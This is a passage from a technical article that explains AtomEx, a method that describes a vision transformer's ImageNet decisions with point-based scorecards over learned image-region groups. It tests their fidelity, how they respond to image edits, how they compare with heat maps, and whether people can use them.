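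This is stronger evidence than agreement with theory, but it concerns how explanations rank, not whether a surrogate uses the right pattern. Fine-tuning may even change which patterns the network uses, which is the property being tested. If random gaps sometimes hide the windows, a network that used only windows may learn to use wheels, and the wheel-based surrogate would then look more faithful to the original network than it was.

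*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects the output probabilities for edited images instead of retraining the network. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, and could help if, for example, blanking out any part of a scan makes a medical classifier more likely to predict "healthy". Correcting the outputs doesn't show which pattern caused a change, so it doesn't replace a control edit.

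Burger treats the validity of the edits as a separate check from fidelity, and the results on fillings support this. A tester can repeat each deletion with several fillings, each with its own matched control, and give most weight to effects that appear with every filling. Real photographs that show one pattern without another that usually accompanies it, such as a bus with its wheels hidden behind a wall, provide a further check without artificial edges. Such photographs are rare for patterns that nearly always occur together, and they usually differ from ordinary photographs in other ways too.

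## A complete example: explaining a vision transformer

AtomEx, a method from November 2026, applies all of these steps to a single classifier. Tredowicz and colleagues use it to explain a ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with scorecards short enough to apply by hand. Each card covers one class and lists a few kinds of image region. A photograph gets points for each kind that covers enough of it, and is accepted if its points reach a required total. The cards are surrogates fitted to the ViT's decisions, and the ViT stays unchanged.

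### Dividing the image into groups

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Each layer uses attention to update every token with information from the others. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the network computes the class scores from it. ViT-B/16 has patches 16 pixels wide, so a photograph 224 pixels wide gives a 14×14 grid of tokens, each with 768 numbers. AtomEx takes the patch tokens just before the last layer's attention step, which is the last step that passes information from them to the class token.

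A 14×14 grid is too coarse to outline a wheel. AtomEx therefore runs the ViT on sixteen copies of the photograph, shifted across and down in steps of 4 pixels, and interleaves the tokens into a 56×56 grid. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) had already combined outputs from several shifted grids, because the evidence available to a pixel near an edge depends on where the patch boundaries fall. In AtomEx, the finer grid sharpens the regions but doesn't improve the imitation. For beagles, the regions shrank from 37% of the image to 22%, at about the same fidelity.

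AtomEx then learns twenty prototypes for the class, each a list of 768 numbers, and assigns every grid position to the prototype that its token most resembles. The positions that share a prototype form a group. Each prototype is a pattern detector that responds with 1 inside its group and 0 elsewhere, and pooling by area turns its map into one number:

aₖ = (number of positions in group k) / 3,136

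Every position belongs to exactly one group, so the detectors compete, and a position that counts as a window can't also count as dark glass. Only ten of the groups can affect the score. The other ten are discard groups for positions that show sky, grass or anything else not needed for the explanation.

### Learning compact groups

The prototypes start as the centres of token clusters. The ten clusters whose presence differs most between accepted and rejected images become the used groups. Training then adjusts the prototypes until the maps of the used groups are enough to predict the ViT's decision.

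A small convolutional network makes this prediction from the group maps alone, without access to the photograph or the tokens. It multiplies each map by a positive or negative number and then applies only operations whose output can't fall when their input rises. This makes the network monotone, so moving a position from a discard group to a positive group can't lower the score, and moving it to a negative group can't raise it. The direction of each group's influence is therefore fixed, but its size can depend on the other groups nearby.

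Training minimises

balanced log loss + 0.05 × total variation

The log loss measures disagreement with the ViT about whether the class has the highest score. Total variation measures how much boundary the used groups have. If Aₖ(i) is the degree to which position i belongs to group k, total variation is proportional to

Σₖ Σ | Aₖ(i) − Aₖ(j) |

where the inner sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring positions i and j. A solid 4×4 block of positions has 16 borders with its surroundings, while 16 isolated positions have 64, so the penalty favours compact pieces. Neighbouring positions usually come from different shifted copies, so the penalty also discourages groups that change when the patch grid moves.

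Tredowicz and colleagues tested this on the beagle, school bus and valley classes, with three training runs each. The penalty reduced the area of the used groups from 52% of the image to 20% on average, with no loss of fidelity. Each group had 11 to 19 separate pieces instead of 32 to 53. Penalising area alone made the beagle groups just as small but left them more fragmented. Even with the total-variation penalty, about 28% of the used area for beagle and school bus lay in specks smaller than one patch.

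Without the discard groups, every position has to join a used group, including positions in the background. In a test without them, fidelity stayed high (98.6% for beagle and 99.8% for school bus), but the positive groups covered about three times as much of the image. As with the choice between factorisation methods, fidelity did not indicate which explanation was more readable.

### Why the scorecard comes last

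After training, Tredowicz and colleagues freeze the groups, set the network aside and fit a card to the ViT's decisions:

accept if Σₖ pₖ · [aₖ > mₖ] ≥ T

The bracket is 1 if group k covers more than its threshold mₖ and 0 otherwise, pₖ is a whole number of points, and T is the required total. The main version of the card uses only the positive groups. With fixed thresholds, finding the points is a logistic regression with non-negative weights. To choose the thresholds, a search tries new values for one group at a time. Rounding the points to whole numbers lowered fidelity by only 0.01 percentage points on average.

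Cards like this are an old tool. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes their wide use in medicine and criminal justice, where people predict a risk by adding and subtracting a few small numbers. Their inputs are usually facts in a record, such as a patient's age, whereas AtomEx has to learn its inputs from images.

Learning the groups and the card together would be simpler, but the thresholds make this difficult. Neural networks learn by following slopes, and a rule that jumps from 0 to 2 points is flat except at the jump. When Tredowicz and colleagues trained the card directly, the thresholds stayed near their starting values and the groups grew until they passed the thresholds. The groups the card used then covered 32% of the image for beagle and 26% for school bus, compared with 22% and 18% for the two-stage method.

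This supports learning the groups with a smooth model first, but that model doesn't have to be the monotone network. Replacing it with one smooth S-shaped curve per group gave cards that were, on average, at least as faithful to the ViT's outputs. The monotone network's advantage was that its negative groups were less likely to respond to almost any image.

### The school-bus card

Tredowicz and colleagues named each group by looking at the pieces of photographs in it. The ViT does not classify the ambulance in the table as a school bus.

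| Group | Points available | Points for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Roof signs and lights | 4 | 0 |
| Rows of windows | 4 | 0 |
| Yellow panels | 4 | 0 |
| Wheels | 2 | 2 |
| Dark glass | 2 | 0 |
| Road | 2 | 0 |
| Total (5 needed) | 18 | 2 |

The example school bus in Tredowicz and colleagues' paper scores 14 points, so the card accepts it easily. The ambulance also has some dark glass, but not enough to pass the threshold.

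No group is enough alone, but a 4-point group is enough with any other group, and the three 2-point groups are enough together. The points largely reflect how specific each group is to buses. The wheel group appears on 78% of the other road vehicles that the ViT rejects and the dark-glass group on 63%, compared with 9% for roof signs and 11% for yellow panels.

The road group is context, since about 98% of its pixels lie outside every bus part that human annotators marked. It can still change the result. A minibus with wheels and dark glass earns 4 points and fails, but with enough road beneath it, it would earn 6 and pass. The card therefore shows that road helps predict the ViT's answer, but not that the ViT relies on road.

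### The beagle card

The beagle card needs 6 points. The last two columns show how much of the image each group covers in a photograph of a beagle and in one of a black dog that the ViT rejects.

| Group | Points | Area needed | Beagle | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 5 | 0.64% | 5.23% | 0.03% |
| Paws and legs | 2 | 0.86% | 1.34% | 0.13% |
| Muzzle and face | 2 | 4.82% | 4.21% | 0.19% |
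| Ears | 2 | 0.67% | 4.66% | 10.84% |
| Neck and back | 2 | 1.28% | 4.62% | 1.28% |

The beagle earns 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 points. It misses only the points for the muzzle, which count only in close-ups. The black dog earns 2 points for its ears and 2 for its back, a total of 4.

The black dog has a head, but the tokens there resemble other prototypes more closely. "Top of the head" is therefore shorthand for something like "top of a beagle-like head", and a reader who took the name literally would misapply the card.

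The names also depend on the training run. In three runs, the positive regions for school buses overlapped well (0.75 on a scale where 1 is identical), and the runs divided the bus into nearly the same parts. For beagles the overlap was 0.55, and one run had no group matching another run's muzzle group. The card is therefore more reliable about roughly where the beagle evidence lies than about how that evidence divides into head, muzzle and ears.

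### How close is the card to a plain weighted sum?

The card gives no extra points for area beyond a group's threshold, unlike a plain sum with mean pooling. The black dog's ears cover sixteen times the threshold area but add only 2 points. The card still has the general form, with pooled responses of 0 or 1 and a bias of −T. The monotone network doesn't have that form, because it can combine neighbouring groups before pooling.

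In practice, the network hardly uses this freedom. For about 1,500 pairs of a test image and a training run, Tredowicz and colleagues switched off every possible subset of the groups present and recorded the network's score each time. Adding one amount per group explained 99.97% of the variance in these scores. The amounts can differ between images, so the score need not be proportional to area. This result applies to the surrogate and doesn't show whether the ViT adds up evidence in the same way.

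For the ambulance, dark glass adds 2.2 to the network's school-bus score and wheels add 1.5, while the two main negative groups subtract 6.4 and 10.7. The network therefore rejects the ambulance because of strong evidence against a bus, whereas the card, which has no negative groups, rejects it because there is too little evidence for one. Both answers are right, but someone who read only the card would miss most of what determined the network's answer.

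A logistic regression can also replace the card. It adds up all ten group areas, each with a positive or negative weight. The table compares balanced agreement with the ViT.

| Rule | Beagle, school bus and valley | Twenty random classes |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone network | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Logistic regression on areas | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Scorecard | 99.0% | 98.4% |

Thresholds and whole-number points make the rule easier to apply by hand. They are not needed for fidelity, since the sum agrees with the ViT slightly more often than the card does.

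When Tredowicz and colleagues replaced the monotone network with a weighted sum of areas while learning the groups, fidelity was at least as good, but the used groups grew from 26% to 37% of the image for beagle and from 16% to 31% for school bus. With a sum, every extra position in a positive group raises the score, so training favors larger groups. The monotone network's response levels off, so a compact piece can supply most of the evidence.

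### Fidelity and close look-alikes

Tredowicz and colleagues drew the twenty classes at random by a rule fixed in advance and replaced none, so they could not pick classes that made the method look good. They trained three models per class, and 58 of the 60 cards used four to six groups. The cards' loss of half a percentage point relative to the network is small but probably real (95% interval 0.13 to 0.88 points). A handful of region types is therefore enough to predict whether the ViT will accept an image, provided most rejected images are unrelated to the class.

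Performance is much worse on the five classes that the ViT's last layer treats as most similar. The table gives the share of these images that each surrogate rejects, counting only images that the ViT also rejects.

| Class | Monotone network | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty random classes | 65% | 62% |
| School bus | 71% | 63% |
| Beagle | 34% | 16% |

Among the random classes, the network's figure ranged from 29% for paddle to 96% for rapeseed. The beagle card accepts most bassets and foxhounds because they share the parts it counts. A fire engine scored 8 points on the school-bus card for windows, dark glass and wheels, although both the ViT and the network rejected it.

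Letting the beagle card subtract points roughly doubled the share of look-alikes it rejected, but across the random classes the same change raised the share only from 62% to 63%. Many of the negative groups were too general to identify a particular rival class. A decision tree with six yes-or-no tests on the same areas rejected 72%, although it agreed with the ViT less often on the ordinary test set. A tree can require a group to be absent, which a card with only positive points can't do.

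Even a few wrong acceptances matter when the class is rare. Tredowicz and colleagues estimate that if the ViT accepted one image in a thousand, it would accept only about 9% of the images that the beagle network accepts. The beagle card explains reasonably well why an image was classified as a beagle rather than a bus, but poorly why it wasn't classified as a basset.

### What happens when someone edits the image

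To test the groups on the ViT itself, Tredowicz and colleagues replaced one group's pixels with the pixels at the same positions in another photograph. As a control, they replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image. They measured the ViT's margin, which is the class score minus the highest score of any other class. The ViT accepts the image when the margin is positive.

| Deleting one positive group | Beagle | School bus |
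|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the ViT's margin | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| Average fall after the control edit | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Groups that beat their control | 66% | 63% |
| Network's score and ViT's margin move the same way | 72% | 77% |
| Edits that change the ViT's decision | 84 of 1,040 | 79 of 1,216 |
| Of these, edits that also change the network's decision | 2 | 3 |
| Of these, edits that also change the card's decision | 2 | 8 |

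The positive groups pass the test as a set. Deleting one hurts the ViT about twice as much as deleting the same shape elsewhere, and about two thirds beat their control, compared with half expected by chance. This is modest support for the set, but it doesn't validate any particular group, such as road. The negative groups did worse. They beat their controls in 51% to 61% of deletions on similar classes, and in only 50% to 55% when a flat colour filled the gap, so their signs are best treated as facts about the surrogate rather than the ViT.

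The network's score usually moves in the same direction as the ViT's, but the network changes its decision in only 2–4% of the cases where the ViT does. These results are compatible because a score can fall without crossing the decision threshold. Whether it crosses depends on how far above the threshold it started.

The surrogates accept many images with points to spare. The illustrated beagle has 11 points and needs 6, so the card would accept it even without the 5 points for its head. The median beagle photograph has 6 points more than it needs, and the median bus has 7 more. No group on these cards is worth more than 5 points, so losing one group can't make the card reject such an image. The ViT sometimes has a smaller margin, so a fall of about one point in that margin can be enough to change its prediction.

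The edits therefore support the statement that these regions tend to count in favour of the class. However, the card is misleading as a guide to what would happen if part of the object were hidden. It suggests that the remaining parts would usually be enough, but in most cases where the ViT's prediction changed, they were not.

Pasting a positive school-bus group into a photograph that the ViT had rejected changed the card's decision in 14.1% of cases and the ViT's in 0.2%. Points that are sufficient on the card often don't change the ViT's decision, at least in pasted images.

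Tredowicz and colleagues tried to make the network behave more like the ViT by training it on the ViT's confidence as well as its decisions. The network then followed 12% of the changed decisions, but it matched the direction of the ViT's changes no more often than before.

### Comparison with heat maps

A scorecard includes a map of the regions it counts, which we can compare with an ordinary heat map to see which locates the evidence better. One strong competitor is the heat-map method *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024). Attention determines how much each token draws on every other token. LeGrad calculates how sensitive the class score is to each attention value, discards the negative sensitivities, and averages the rest into one number per patch. It repeats this for several layers and averages the maps.

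Tredowicz and colleagues compared AtomEx with nine heat-map methods on the same ViT. They cut every map down to the area of AtomEx's positive groups, so no method could gain by highlighting more of the image. The table gives the share of each method's region that lies inside a box drawn around the object. It also shows how much more often the ViT's decision changed when that region was replaced than when the same shape was replaced elsewhere. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. The disk is a circle in the middle of the image.

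| Region | In the box, beagle | In the box, bus | Extra changed decisions, beagle | Extra changed decisions, bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtomEx | 95.0% | 94.7% | 70 points | 70 points |
| LeGrad | 98.3% | 96.5% | 72 points | 74 points |
| AttnLRP | 90.1% | 87.2% | 88 points | 83 points |
| Centred disk | 95.7% | 81.6% | 24 points | 6 points |

For beagles, the box test is nearly useless, since a disk placed without regard to the image does as well as AtomEx. The replacement test clearly separates the two. It also favours AttnLRP, whose regions fit the boxes less well, so a region that stays on the object doesn't necessarily capture what the ViT uses. These comparisons used only 43 beagle and 49 bus photographs. For valleys, which have no boxes, AtomEx's region changed decisions about as often as the disk did.

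LeGrad or AttnLRP is a better choice for readers who only want to know where the evidence is in an image. AtomEx is useful for readers who also want parts that recur across images and a rule for combining them.

AtomEx reads tokens after nearly all of the ViT's attention layers, so, as with other late-layer features, the evidence credited to a region may have come from elsewhere in the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured this effect in classifiers that explain their predictions through parts or prototypes. After a bird part was replaced with a flat colour, five such classifiers still credited that part with 66% to 86% of its original evidence. Letting each part's tokens exchange information only among themselves reduced accuracy on 200 bird species by 33 to 82 percentage points.

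Tomczyk and colleagues didn't test AtomEx, and its groups may depend on context to a different degree. Their results are still evidence against reading "2 points for wheels" as 2 points for the pixels of the wheels alone. They also built a classifier that processes each part separately and lets parts interact only through explicit pairs. The effects it assigned to its parts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effects of removing them, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. This agreement comes from the design of the new classifier, so it isn't available for an existing ViT.

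### Other classifiers

AtomEx transferred well to DeiT-III, a vision transformer with the same patch grid but different training. Fidelity averaged 99.1%, and the used groups covered 20% to 26% of the image.

On Swin-B, the groups no longer followed the object. This failure couldn't be detected from fidelity, which stayed between 98.8% and 99.6%. For beagles, the positive groups fitted the boxes worse than a centred disk did at every strength of the total-variation penalty, and for school buses they beat the disk at only one of the three strengths. The groups also tended to occupy the same part of the frame across photographs. Swin-B has coarser 32-pixel cells, a different attention scheme and a different final layer, and Tredowicz and colleagues didn't test these differences separately.

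They also explained a chest X-ray classifier that gives a separate score to each medical finding. The surrogate networks reached about 94% balanced agreement for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 95% for edema (fluid in the lungs). Radiologists had outlined the affected areas in the test images. For effusion, the positive groups overlapped these outlines much better than a centred box did (0.225 against 0.085, where 1 is a perfect match). For edema, they did not clearly beat the box (0.251 against 0.235), but three heat-map methods did.

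The best form of card also depended on the finding. For edema, a card that counted points for normal-looking lung, and reported edema unless they reached a threshold, agreed with the classifier 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.0% for a card that counted signs of edema. For effusion, the two forms were about equal. A medical decision can therefore be simpler to describe by the absence of healthy tissue, which a card limited to positive evidence can't express.

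The surrogate's response to edits was also much closer to the original classifier's on X-rays than on ImageNet. When deletions changed the classifier's decision on a positive scan, the surrogate's decision changed too in 72% of cases for effusion and 59% for edema. Tredowicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the decision on a finding depends on one score, whereas an ImageNet class has to outscore 999 others. The classifier, the kind of image and the grid also differed, so this explanation is only plausible. Still, the result shows that the poor response to edits on ImageNet is not inherent in the method.

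A group's sign can be wrong even when the group corresponds to something the classifier uses. In heart ultrasound videos, AtomEx found groups that corresponded to colour Doppler, the coloured overlay that shows blood flow. Removing the colour changed the scores of all four video classifiers tested, but the scores changed in the direction the groups' signs implied for only one classifier. For the others, the same coloured region could count for or against a heart defect depending on its colours, which a single signed group can't represent.

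### Can people use the card?

Tredowicz and colleagues asked 30 people to predict the ViT's answers from its scorecards. The cards were for prairie chicken, beagle and school bus, but participants were not told these names. For each card, they studied six solved examples and then answered yes or no for eight new photographs.

| Photographs | Number | Agreement with the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Target class, ViT accepts | 9 | 79.3% |
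| Look-alike, ViT accepts | 3 | 63.3% |
| Look-alike, card wrongly accepts | 3 | 30.0% |
| Look-alike, card and ViT reject | 6 | 53.3% |
| Other object of the same kind, both reject | 3 | 45.6% |
| All | 24 | 60.4% |

Guessing would score 50%, and following the cards perfectly would score 87.5%, because the researchers deliberately included three card errors. Participants did clearly better than chance overall, but not on prairie chicken alone (56.7%). They also said yes too often, accepting 65% of the photographs when the ViT accepted half.

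When the card was wrong, participants agreed with it 70% of the time, which suggests that it influenced them. However, they could also have formed an impression of the target from the solved examples and said yes to anything similar. Someone who guessed the hidden category and checked whether each photograph showed it would score 21 out of 24, the same as someone who applied the cards perfectly. No comparison group saw the examples without the cards, so the study can't show how much of the 60.4% was due to the scoring rule.

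Tomczyk and colleagues did compare explanations, in a pilot study with 33 people. Participants correctly predicted the decisions of the classifier with separate parts 51.5% of the time, compared with 38.4% when they saw a Grad-CAM heat map. That difference was not statistically significant; only the difference from one of the other part-based classifiers was. The tasks and classifiers also differed, so we can't rank the two methods from these figures. A similar study of AtomEx, showing cards to one group and heat maps or only solved examples to another, would test whether the points and thresholds help people.
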